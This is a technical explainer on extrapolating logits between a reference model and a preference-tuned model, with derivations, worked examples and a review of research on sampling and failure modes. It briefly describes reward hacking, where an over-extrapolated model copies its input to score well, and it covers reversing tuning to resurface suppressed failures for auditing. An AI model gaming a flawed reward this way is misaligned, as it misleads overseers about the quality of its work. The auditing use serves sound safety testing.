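# Extrapolating beyond an aligned language model: when amplifying the change made by preference tuning works and when it breaks down

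## Two models, their scores and the range between them

Logit extrapolation amplifies the change that a round of training made to a language model, without any further training. It compares the scores that two versions of the model, one from before the training and one from after, give to every possible next word. It then moves the scores further in the direction the training shifted them. The result is a third model that exists only as this calculation, repeated for every word of output. The method is most clearly justified when the training was preference tuning, the stage that makes a chatbot's answers more like the ones people choose. Even then, the result can range from a better model to one that produces gibberish, depending on the two original models and how far it extrapolates beyond them.

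### From scores to probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a single character) at a time. At each step, the model takes the prompt and the text so far and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so every token gets a positive probability and the total is 1. A sampler draws one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

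Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels in the division. Only the differences between logits matter. The odds of one token over another grow exponentially with the difference between their logits, by a factor of about 2.7 for each increase of 1. The logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant, so they can be used in place of the logits.

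### What preference tuning changes

Preference tuning turns a reference model into an aligned model. The reference model is usually a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, which developers have already trained on demonstrations of good answers. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between answers to train a separate reward model, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its answers earn higher rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers to widen the gap between their probabilities, measuring each probability relative to the reference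 model's.

Both methods aim at the same objective, which is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(aligned model ‖ reference model).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of log(P/Q) over samples from P, where P is the model in training and Q is the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows quickly when the model in training puts a lot of probability on text that the reference model would almost never generate. According to Lambert, a KL penalty was still the most popular form of regularization in RLHF in 2026.

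The regularization strength β controls how strongly the aligned model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. A high β keeps the two models close, so the aligned model learns little. If β is low, the aligned model can drift towards whatever the reward model scores highly, and Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language and too many special characters among the results.

The log ratio measures the difference between the two models at a token. It is the token's log-probability under the aligned model minus its log-probability under the reference model, and a response's log ratio is the sum over its tokens. If the aligned model is the exact optimum of the objective above, then β times a response's log ratio, called the implicit reward, equals the response's reward apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. A trained network at best comes near that optimum. DPO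 in particular often lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected answers, but lowers the rejected ones more, and Lambert reports that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to behavior absent from the training data. A log ratio may therefore contain unintended changes, and scaling it up scales those too.

### Moving along the line

The calculation that combines the two models is short:

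softmax[λ × aligned logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits]

Combining the two models' logits, with weight λ on the aligned model and 1 − λ on the reference model, gives the reference model at λ = 0 and the aligned model at λ = 1. This is the same as starting from the reference logits and adding λ times the change that tuning made. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proposed this as a substitute for retraining. They prove for whole responses that, under ideal conditions, weight λ gives the model that training at strength β/λ would have given. A model actually trained afresh at β/λ is called the retrained model, and it is the natural standard of comparison.

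With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the logits at one step are a point in a 50,000-dimensional space, and the two models give two such points. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. For two points, it is the line segment between them. Interpolation uses values of λ from 0 to 1, which keep the combined logits on that segment. Extrapolation uses values outside that range. At λ = 2, the aligned model has weight 2 and the reference model has weight −1. The weights still sum to 1, so the combined logits stay on the same straight line, but they lie past the aligned end of the segment. When λ is below 0, they lie past the reference end.

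Liu and colleagues raised the convex hull question for aligned models. They pointed out that weights of 2, 5 and 10 take the combined logits outside the hull, and chose those weights to test whether the formula could still approximate a retrained model there.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the aligned model gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For λ = 2, squaring each aligned probability and dividing by the reference probability gives 0.980, 0.133 and 0.050. Dividing these by their sum, 1.163, gives the new probabilities of 0.842, 0.115 and 0.043. The same procedure with different exponents gives the probabilities for other values of λ.

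| λ | Token A | Token B | Token C | KL divergence from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.296 | 0.373 | 0.331 | 0.093 |
| 0 (reference) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.250 | 0.145 | 0.023 |
| 1 (aligned) | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.842 | 0.115 | 0.043 | 0.263 |

The odds of A over B are 1.67 to 1 in the reference model, 3.5 to 1 in the aligned model and 7.35 to 1 at λ = 2, so each unit of λ multiplies them by 2.1. The KL divergence grows less evenly, roughly tripling when λ doubles from 1 to 2. The same λ can also represent different amounts of change for different pairs of models, because one round of tuning may have moved the logits much further than another. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) make this point about their own version of the scale in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, and use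 KL divergence to compare different fine-tunes.

It matters that the arithmetic happens on logits, because softmax turns any finite logits into a proper probability distribution. Applying the weights 2 and −1 directly to the probabilities would give 0.9, 0.1 and 0, but weights of 3 and −2 would give 1.1, 0 and −0.1, which are not valid probabilities. With logits, a language model has well-defined probabilities even at λ = 10, though the text it writes may not make sense. Diffusion image generators have no such guarantee. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which extends the method to them, warns that a covariance matrix it uses can become invalid above λ = 1.

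One risk is that a high λ can greatly raise the probability of a token that is very unlikely under both models, because its log ratio may still be large. Some methods guard against this with a plausibility cutoff, which removes tokens before sampling if their probability under the aligned model is too small. A typical rule keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely one. In the example, the threshold would be 0.07, and the rule would keep all three tokens.

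### The same calculation in other notations

Several lines of research use the same formula with different letters. Contrastive decoding combines a strong "expert" model with a weak "amateur" and favors tokens that the expert rates much more highly than the amateur does. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, write the combined logits as (1 + β) × expert − β × amateur, and later work such as *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still uses this form. With the aligned model as expert and the reference model as amateur, λ = 1 + β. Here β is the strength of the penalty on the amateur, so increasing it moves the result away from the reference model. Increasing the regularization strength, also written β, keeps the result closer to the reference model.

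Reichherzer and colleagues study failures that fine-tuning has made rare. Their α is 0 at the reference model and −1 at the fine-tuned one, so λ = −α. Positive values of α extrapolate past the reference model, away from the fine-tuned one, to bring the suppressed failure back.

| Source | Symbol | Reference model | Aligned model | Past the aligned model | Past the reference model | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
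| Liu and colleagues | λ | 0 | 1 | above 1 | below 0 | λ |
| O'Brien and Lewis | β | −1 | 0 | above 0 | below −1 | λ = 1 + β |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | α | 0 | −1 | below −1 | above 0 | λ = −α |

A contrastive β of 0.5, the default of O'Brien and Lewis, is therefore λ = 1.5, which is outside the hull. Their α is a separate parameter, the threshold of the plausibility cutoff. The conversion from β to λ covers only the arithmetic. Their main expert has 65 billion parameters and their amateur has 1.5 billion, and neither was made from the other by preference tuning, so the link between λ and a retrained model does not apply to that pair.

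### Why anyone would leave the range

One reason to sweep λ is to save training runs. Developers usually find a good β by training several models at different strengths and comparing them, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Sweeping λ needs only the two models that already exist. If the original β was too high, the better settings all lie above λ = 1, so the sweep must include extrapolation to find them. However, running both models doubles decoding time and memory. Liu and colleagues suggest using the sweep to pick promising strengths and retraining only at those. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this doubling by training a single model to imitate the combined one.

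Others extrapolate to try to get a better model. Going further should help if tuning moved the model in a good direction and stopped too early, though the formula can't establish that it stopped too early. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) applies the idea to the weights of two checkpoints instead of their logits, with no additional training. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) applies it during distillation, the training of a student model on a teacher's outputs or probabilities. In mathematics and coding, scaling the teacher's implicit reward by a factor above 1 produced a student that outperformed all of its specialized teachers of the same size.

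Auditors use the extrapolated model for testing and never intend to deploy it. Training sometimes introduces odd behavior that is too rare for ordinary tests to catch, and Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes exaggerating the effect of training until such behavior appears. Reversing the effect of training helps to measure a failure that training has suppressed. In the running example of Reichherzer and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on secure code has to compare two secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and fails if it writes a plain equality test. Two thousand samples typically contain no failures, either before or after fine-tuning, and measuring both rates by direct sampling takes a few hundred thousand. Pushing λ well below 0 makes the failure common enough to count with far fewer samples, but the true rate must then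 be worked out from that count.

### Two ways to go wrong

An extrapolated model can perform badly for two reasons. In an approximation failure, it behaves differently from the model that retraining at β/λ would produce, though the retrained model might still be good. In a reward failure, it behaves much like the retrained model, but both are worse than the aligned model because they optimize a flawed reward too far.

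Overfitting to a reward can make a model worse even without extrapolation. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), whose summarization experiments Liu and colleagues review, trained models that strayed to varying degrees from the reference model and asked people to judge the summaries. Quality first rose as the models gained more reward, then fell as they overfitted to it. An extrapolation that matched those models perfectly would have shown the same decline.

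After an approximation failure, a real training run at the lower β may be worth doing, since the extrapolated model was a misleading guide to its result. After a reward failure, that run would be wasted, and developers need a better reward or a smaller λ. The two failures can occur together, and both can end in degeneration, a loss of coherence or usefulness with symptoms such as stray tokens, repetition, copying or runaway length.

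Bad text alone seldom identifies the cause. Liu and colleagues describe a model tuned to rewrite lists of arguments without adding anything. At λ = 5, it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters between them. They interpret the copying as reward hacking, which is plausible because copying could score well under a reward that penalizes additions. The stray characters are harder to explain that way and look more like approximation error. If the original β was 0.1, training a model at β = 0.1/5 = 0.02 would show which of the two problems it shares.

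## Why a combination outside the range can be exact

The claim that weight λ reproduces training at strength β/λ follows from a few lines of algebra, none of which requires λ to be 1 or less. But the algebra applies to the probabilities of whole responses, while the method mixes logits one token at a time. The two always agree at λ = 0 and λ = 1, but they usually differ at other values, even if training worked perfectly.

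### From the objective to the geometric mixture

Fix a prompt, and let ref(y) be the reference model's probability for a complete response y and r(y) the reward for it. Training searches for the distribution π over responses that maximizes

Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × log[π(y) / ref(y)]

where both sums run over all possible responses. The solution is the reference distribution reweighted by an exponential of the reward:

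aligned(y) = ref(y) × exp[r(y)/β] / C

The constant C is the sum of ref(y) × exp[r(y)/β] over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β × log[aligned(y) / ref(y)] + β × log C

Putting this expression into the objective makes the reference terms cancel, which leaves

β × log C − β × KL(π ‖ aligned)

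The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals the aligned distribution, so that distribution is the unique optimum. The equation for r(y) also gives the implicit reward, which is the first term on the right. The second term depends only on the prompt.

Now change the strength to β/λ. The new optimum is proportional to ref(y) × exp[λ × r(y)/β]. Since exp[r(y)/β] equals C times the probability ratio, this gives

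retrained(y) ∝ ref(y) × [aligned(y) / ref(y)]^λ = aligned(y)^λ × ref(y)^(1 − λ)

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1". The factor C^λ is the same for every response, so it disappears into that constant. Liu and colleagues call the result a geometric mixture.

In this derivation λ only multiplies the reward, and multiplying by 2 is as valid as multiplying by 0.5. The aligned model sits at λ = 1 because of the β its developers chose, and a different β would have put the end of the segment somewhere else. Negative values also have a meaning, since the mixture at λ = −1 is the optimum for the opposite reward, −r(y), at the original strength.

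### What the proof assumes

The first assumption is that the aligned model is the optimum. This can fail because training runs stop early, networks can't represent every distribution, and some reinforcement learning uses no KL penalty. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, use the same formula to combine several models tuned on different rewards. They point out that even if the tuned models are not optimal for the rewards used in training, the combination over whole responses is exactly optimal for the implicit reward. For a single aligned model, the formula therefore always gives the exact result of retraining on some reward, though that reward may not be the one the developers used.

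The second assumption is that the two models have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to the same responses. The exact optimum always satisfies this because it multiplies each reference probability by a positive number. Softmax outputs also satisfy it. The assumption can fail when a sampler removes unlikely tokens from each model separately before mixing. If a token has probability 0 under the reference model but not under the aligned model, interpolation silently removes it, while extrapolation above λ = 1 divides by zero.

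Extrapolation also requires the weights of all responses to have a finite sum, which is always true for interpolation. Suppose that after each token the reference model stops with probability 0.5 and the aligned model with probability 0.1. This aligned model is the optimum for a reward that rises by a fixed amount with every extra token. At λ = 2, each further token multiplies a response's weight by 0.9²/0.5 = 1.62, so the sum of the weights is infinite and no optimum exists at strength β/2. A length limit makes the sum finite, but the optimum then puts most of its probability on responses at or near the limit. Mixing the models token by token still gives a valid probability distribution here, with an average length of 82 tokens, compared with 10 for the aligned model and 2 for the reference model. If the reward has an upper bound, the sum is always finite.

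Finally, the proof reweights whole responses. This is the assumption that the practical method breaks every time it runs.

### What token-by-token mixing leaves out

Let h be the prompt and the tokens written so far, and let v be a candidate for the next token. Under the exact mixture, the probability of v after h is the total weight of all responses that start with h and v, divided by the total weight of all responses that start with h. Every weight is a product over tokens, and the factors that belong to h cancel. What remains is

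exact(v | h) ∝ ref(v | h) × [aligned(v | h) / ref(v | h)]^λ × Z(h, v)

The last factor collects everything that could come after v:

Z(h, v) = Σ ref(c | h, v) × [aligned(c | h, v) / ref(c | h, v)]^λ

where c runs over all possible continuations. In words, Z is the reference model's average, over continuations, of the probability ratio raised to the power λ.

Mixing logits computes everything in the formula for exact(v | h) except Z. Liu and colleagues accept this as an approximation because the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length, making it infeasible to sum over them all. (Their paper also uses the letter Z, but for the sum over the next token alone.) When Z is the same for every candidate token, it cancels, so omitting it doesn't change the result. This is always true at the last token, where nothing can follow.

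At every step, Z equals 1 at λ = 0, where it is the sum of the reference probabilities of all continuations, and at λ = 1, where it is the sum of the aligned probabilities. Each term in Z is ref(c) × exp[λ × s(c)], where s(c) is the continuation's log ratio. As a function of λ, each term curves upward, or stays constant if s(c) = 0, so Z also curves upward or stays flat. Since Z is 1 at λ = 0 and λ = 1, it must be at most 1 between them (interpolation) and at least 1 outside them (extrapolation in either direction). It equals 1 at any other λ only if the two models agree on the probability of every continuation.

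The size of Z also has a standard name. The Rényi divergence of order λ, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence as the case λ = 1, is defined as

D_λ(aligned ‖ reference) = log[Σ aligned(c)^λ × ref(c)^(1 − λ)] / (λ − 1)

The sum inside the logarithm is Z, so log Z = (λ − 1) × D_λ. For positive λ, the divergence D_λ is never negative, so the sign of λ − 1 determines the direction of the correction. When λ is between 0 and 1, the exact mixture shifts probability away from tokens after which the two models disagree strongly. When λ is above 1, it shifts probability towards them. It also does so when λ is below 0, because λ − 1 and D_λ are then both negative and their product is positive. Token-by-token extrapolation therefore gives too little weight to a token whose main effect is to lead to a part of the conversation that tuning changed a lot.

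### A two-step example

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B, and the reference and aligned models both give each a probability of 0.5. After A, the models agree completely. After B, the reference model gives 0.9 to C and 0.1 to D, while the aligned model gives 0.1 to C and 0.9 to D.

Both models give the first token the same probabilities, so token-by-token mixing gives B a probability of 0.5 for every λ. The exact mixture multiplies the weight of A by 1 and the weight of B by Z. At λ = 0.5, Z after B is √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6, so the exact probability of B is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. At λ = 2, Z is 0.1²/0.9 + 0.9²/0.1 = 8.11, so the exact probability is 8.11/9.11, or about 0.89.

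| λ | Z after B | Exact probability of B | Token-by-token probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8.11 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.73 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8.11 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

For λ between 0 and 1, Z in this example never falls below 0.6, so the error in the probability of B is at most 0.125. As λ increases above 1, Z grows without limit, and by λ = 3 the exact mixture almost never starts with A.

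The reward explains why the first token should change at all. With β = 1, the implicit reward is 0 for anything that starts with A, −2.2 for B followed by C and +2.2 for B followed by D. The reference model usually follows B with C, so choosing B gives it a negative reward on average. The aligned model has learned to usually follow B with D, which raises the average reward after B to 1.76 but also adds 1.76 nats of KL divergence. At β = 1 the KL penalty cancels the reward, so B is worth the same as A and training doesn't change how often the model picks each one. Halving β halves the penalty, which makes B the better choice, and a model retrained at that strength would learn to pick it.

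Token-by-token mixing misses this shift. At β = 0.5, the exact mixture scores 0.76 on the objective, the token-by-token mixture 0.52 and the original aligned model 0.44. Token-by-token extrapolation therefore achieves only about a quarter of the available improvement over the aligned model. The approximation causes this loss, even with flawless models and a flawless reward.

### Ways to put the missing factor back

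Researchers have studied the same gap most closely in a simpler setting with only one model. The power distribution raises the model's probability for each whole response to a power α above 1 and renormalizes, which makes likely responses even more likely. For responses of a fixed length, it is the geometric mixture with λ = α and a reference model that gives every token the same probability. The token-by-token version is low-temperature sampling at temperature 1/α.

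Karan and Du (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Sampling* that low-temperature sampling differs from sampling from the power distribution. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all the responses that start with a token, then raises the total to the power α. The power distribution raises each response's probability to the power α first, then adds them up. Compared with low-temperature sampling, it therefore favors a token with one very likely continuation over a token with many mediocre ones. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two-token answers. The first token is a with probability 0.6 or b with probability 0.4. After a, one continuation has probability 0.9, and after b, both have 0.5. At α = 2, low-temperature sampling starts with b 30.8% of the time, and the power distribution does so 21.3% of the time.

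At each step, the token-by-token method divides by a normalizer, the sum of the reweighted probabilities over the vocabulary. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that the two distributions coincide only if the product of these normalizers is the same for every response. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) made the same point about the geometric mixture of two language models and proposed extra training to sample from it.

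One way to restore the missing factor is to estimate it by looking ahead. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives the one-model version of Z, has the model write several completions after each promising candidate token, and averages over them. With two models, the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on which one writes the completions. In the two-step example at λ = 2, nearly all of Z comes from D, which the reference model writes only 10% of the time. Ten completions from the reference model would miss D with probability 0.35, and the estimate would then be 0.01 instead of 8.11. Z is also the aligned model's average of the ratio to the power λ − 1, so it can be estimated from the aligned model's completions instead, and ten of those would almost certainly include D.

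Another approach is sequential Monte Carlo, which Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) use in *Power-SMC*. The algorithm writes a batch of candidate responses in parallel and multiplies each candidate's weight by a correction after every token. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, it duplicates them and discards the light ones. Azizi and colleagues prove that low-temperature sampling is the best way to propose tokens without looking ahead, because the correction then doesn't depend on which token was drawn. By the same argument, sampling from the mixed logits of two models is the best proposal that uses only the current step, and the correction is the step's normalizer. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) applies this kind of sampler to products of a language model with constraints, and *Ensembling Language Models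 with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to weighted products of several language models.

### How much the correction matters in practice

The first results suggested that it matters a good deal. Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with a Markov chain, which repeatedly rewrites a response from a random position onward and accepts or rejects each new version. Azizi and colleagues compared methods on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-7B with α = 4. Low-temperature sampling solved 62.8% of the problems. The Markov chain solved 70.6% but took 28 times as long as ordinary decoding. Power-SMC solved 71.5% and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding.

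Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, dispute the explanation for these gains, finding that none of the three samplers gets close to the power distribution at realistic budgets. In their run of Power-SMC, 64 candidates were equivalent to only about 8 independent ones after 64 tokens, and the final batch came from 6 distinct beginnings. A cruder search, which keeps the likeliest partial responses every 64 tokens and copies them, solved 70.0% of MATH500 with the same base model, against 70.6% for Power-SMC in their tests. The gains seem to come mostly from searching for likely responses, and they provide little evidence about the value of the exact distribution.

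Talwar and colleagues tested that value directly by training models towards the power distribution, using ordinary KL-regularized training with the base model's own log-probability as the reward. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 78.4% on MATH500, compared with 75.4% for low-temperature sampling. Phi-3.5-mini improved from 41.7% to 43.6%, still below the 46.6% of Power-SMC. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into answers that were far too short, because every extra token lowers a response's probability and the power distribution amplifies that penalty. The samplers had avoided this collapse because they approximated the power distribution less accurately.

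The mixture of two models doesn't have this built-in bias toward short answers, because a token's log ratio can be positive or negative. But if the reward has a flaw that appears only over whole responses, an exact sampler will still exploit it more thoroughly than a token-by-token one.

The best evidence on mixtures of tuned models comes from Hamidieh and colleagues. They tuned copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, for simple properties of text such as readability or vocabulary diversity, then combined 2, 4 or 8 of them. For each combination, they sampled 64 responses to each of 16 prompts with the token-by-token method, then reweighted the responses by the product of the step normalizers to approximate the exact mixture. They did this at strength 1 and at a higher strength, which ranged from 1.29 to 2. At strength 1, the tuned models' weights sum to 1 and the reference model's weight is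 0. At the higher strength, the reference model's weight is negative, so the combination is an extrapolation in the sense used here.

| Models combined | KL at strength 1 (nats) | Higher strength | KL at the higher strength (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.29 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.63 | 1.48 |
| 8 | 1.59 | 2.00 | 2.72 |

The KL values measure the divergence between the token-by-token distribution and the exact mixture over a response of up to 96 tokens. The divergence grows with extrapolation, but its largest value is less than 0.03 nats per token. Reweighting changed the average reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations. It also moved the distribution farther from models trained on the combined reward in all six cases, so the missing factor was not what limited the approximation. A plausible reason is that the trained models were not exact optima, in which case there is no particular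 reason to expect an exact mixture of them to match another trained model.

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) reports a similar result for a product of one model's answer distributions, each taken after a different chain of reasoning. A sequence-level correction mostly changed the wording of the answers and had little effect on task performance.

Both results favor the method that needs less compute, but neither tests it where the theory predicts it will do worst. Readability and vocabulary diversity build up gradually over a text, so one choice of token rarely decides how much the models will disagree later. An early decision to refuse a request, call a tool or try a particular proof is closer to the choice between A and B. The reweighted estimates are also noisy at the most extreme settings. With eight models at strength 2, the 64 responses per prompt were equivalent to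 only about 7 equally weighted ones.

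## How small errors grow outside the range

The log ratio is in an exponent, so extrapolation quickly magnifies any error in it. At λ = 5, an error that doubles a token's probability ratio multiplies the token's weight by 32. Such inflated log ratios lead to approximation failures, which are distinct from the reward failures caused by a flawed reward.

### An unlikely token that takes over

Suppose the vocabulary has a good token, a weaker alternative and a junk token that makes no sense in context. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.399999 and 0.000001, and the aligned model gives 0.8, 0.19999 and 0.00001. Tuning moved a fifth of the total probability from the alternative to the good token. It also made the junk token ten times more likely, but nobody would notice because the aligned model still produces it only once in 100,000 draws.

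A token's extrapolated weight is its reference probability times its probability ratio raised to the power λ. The ratios are 1.33 for the good token, 0.5 for the alternative and 10 for the junk token.

| λ | Good token | Alternative | Junk token | 100-token answers containing junk | Average log ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | −0.10 |
| 1 (aligned) | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
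| 2 | 91.4% | 8.6% | 0.009% | 0.9% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 40% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 95.7% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 98% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 99.9% | 100% | 2.30 |

The column for 100-token answers assumes that every step has the same probabilities. The good token is most likely near λ = 4, but at that value 40% of the answers contain junk.

Each unit of λ multiplies the odds of the junk token over the good one by 10/1.33 = 7.5. The odds start at 1 to 600,000 in the reference model, so they become even when 7.5^λ = 600,000, which happens near λ = 6.6. In general, the junk token overtakes the good one at

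λ = log[ref(good) / ref(junk)] / (log ratio of junk − log ratio of good)

The junk token's rarity enters this formula only through a logarithm. With the same ratio of 10, a token a thousand times rarer would still overtake the good token near λ = 10. A decoder that always picks the likeliest token would write the good token at every step below λ = 6.6 and the junk token at every step above it, so its output would show no sign of the problem before that point.

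As λ grows without limit, the mixture's probability concentrates on the token with the largest log ratio, however unlikely that token is under both models. We can see this by dividing every token's weight by the largest probability ratio raised to the power λ. The weight of the token with that ratio is then its reference probability, and the weights of all the others shrink to zero. If several tokens tie for the largest ratio, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities.

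In a real vocabulary, many tokens can have this error. If a thousand junk tokens each had the same two probabilities as the one in the example, their total probability would exceed the good token's near λ = 3.2. Sampling even one junk token can also make the following steps worse, because both models then have to continue a text unlike anything in their training data, where their log ratios are probably less reliable.

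### Where inflated log ratios come from

Training applies little pressure to correct an error of this kind. In the example, the junk token contributes only 0.00002 nats to a KL divergence of 0.092, so it barely affects the KL penalty. DPO puts even less pressure on such tokens, because its loss compares only the answers in its preference pairs.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) gives a minimal example with three possible answers. The data contain one vote for the first answer over the second, one vote for the reverse, and nothing about the third. If the reference model gives the first two answers equal probability, every policy that does the same minimizes the DPO loss, even one that puts nearly all its probability on the third. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, and training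 happens to end at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Extrapolating to λ = 5 then raises the third answer's probability to 94%, though no data supported it.

Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through a tree of choices. DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, all put substantial probability on paths not in the data, while both paths in the data became less likely.

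The log ratio is also a weak reward model in more ordinary cases. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of implicit reward with explicit reward models, which add a scoring layer to a language model's internal representations. Even with the same data, loss and starting model, the implicit rewards relied more on superficial cues in individual tokens and often generalized worse, especially when the wording changed.

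### A small average error is no protection

Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) prove in *D²-OPD* that such failures can occur even when the log ratio is accurate on average. They study distillation toward an extrapolated version of a teacher model, where the teacher corresponds to the aligned model. The appendix considers a set of rare tokens with total probability ρ under the teacher. For any fixed extrapolation strength and any probability m below 1, there is an error in the log ratio that gives those tokens a total probability of m after extrapolation, while the mean-square error under the teacher goes to zero as ρ does.

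The construction adds the same error c to the log ratio of every rare token and, apart from a shared constant, leaves the other tokens alone. Extrapolating to λ multiplies the odds of the rare tokens by exp[(λ − 1) × c]. To bring them from ρ to m, the error must be

c = log[m(1 − ρ) / ((1 − m)ρ)] / (λ − 1)

The mean-square error is then ρ(1 − ρ)c². As ρ shrinks, c grows only logarithmically, so the error approaches zero. The table lists the errors at which the rare tokens receive half of the extrapolated probability.

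| Teacher's probability of the rare tokens (ρ) | Error needed at λ = 2 (nats) | Mean-square error at λ = 2 | Error needed at λ = 5 (nats) | Mean-square error at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.048 | 1.7 | 0.0030 |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 0.0013 | 2.9 | 0.00008 |
| 0.0000001 | 16.1 | 0.00003 | 4.0 | 0.000002 |

At λ = 2 and ρ = 0.00001, the log ratio must be wrong by 11.5 nats, a factor of 100,000, and a well-trained model may rarely make an error that large. At λ = 5, an 18-fold error is enough. In both cases the average error looks very small because it weights each error by how often the teacher samples the token, and the teacher almost never samples these tokens. An accuracy check has to use text sampled from the extrapolated model, so that each error is weighted by how often that model produces the token.

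Fang and colleagues suggest that this effect may also explain why *Learning beyond Teacher* found longer responses under stronger extrapolation. *Learning beyond Teacher* attributes the longer responses partly to a length bias in the implicit reward. Inflated scores for rare tokens that prolong or repeat the reasoning could also lengthen responses, but Fang and colleagues don't test the two explanations against each other.

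### What a limit on distance guarantees

Their remedy is to limit how far the extrapolated distribution may move from the teacher at each step, instead of fixing λ. If the KL divergence from the teacher is at most ε, Proposition 1 guarantees that the probability of the rare tokens is at most

(ε + log 2) / log(1/ρ)

The proof splits the vocabulary into the rare tokens and all others. If the extrapolated distribution gives the rare tokens probability w, its divergence from the teacher is at least w × log(1/ρ) − log 2, where log 2 is the largest possible entropy of a two-way split. Requiring this expression to be at most ε and solving for w gives the bound.

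For ρ = 0.00001 and ε = 1, the bound is about 15%, slightly above the maximum of about 12% found by solving the two-way divergence exactly. The bound is much looser for small ε, because the log 2 term keeps it at 6% or more even when ε is zero and the probability can't change.

The guarantee prevents rare tokens from taking all the probability, but it doesn't make sampling safe. In the junk-token example, the distribution at λ = 5 is 0.47 nats from the aligned model, so a limit of 1 nat would allow it. That limit would take effect near λ = 5.5, where the junk token already has about 10% of the probability. Even a limit of 0.01 nats could allow a token with ρ = 0.00001 to reach 0.2%, enough to appear in about a fifth of 100-token answers.

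Fang and colleagues also restrict the extrapolated distribution to the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, similar to the plausibility cutoff. This restriction seems to provide much of the protection, since a student trained with it and almost no limit on distance still did better than one trained without extrapolation.

### A flawed reward pursued too far

Even without these errors, extrapolation can make a model worse. Suppose the log ratio encodes the training reward perfectly, but the reward differs from what people want. Let s(y) be the log ratio of response y. The exact mixture gives y a probability proportional to ref(y) × exp[λ × s(y)]. When λ rises slightly, this probability changes at the rate

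(probability of y) × [s(y) − average of s]

where the average is over responses from the mixture at the current λ. Responses with an above-average log ratio become likelier, and the others become less likely. Multiplying by any property f(y) and summing over responses shows how the average of that property changes:

rate of change of the average of f = covariance of f and s

When f = s, the covariance is the variance of the log ratio, which is never negative. The expected log ratio therefore never falls as λ rises, and the last column of the junk-token table keeps rising even as the text becomes junk. The KL divergence from the reference model changes with λ at a rate of λ times the same variance, so it also never falls as λ rises through positive values.

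Increasing λ raises true quality only while better responses tend to have higher log ratios. Once the covariance between quality and log ratio turns negative, quality falls. This covariance depends on λ because λ changes the probability of each response. Better responses can have higher log ratios among the aligned model's typical responses but lower ones among the extreme responses that take up most of the probability at larger λ.

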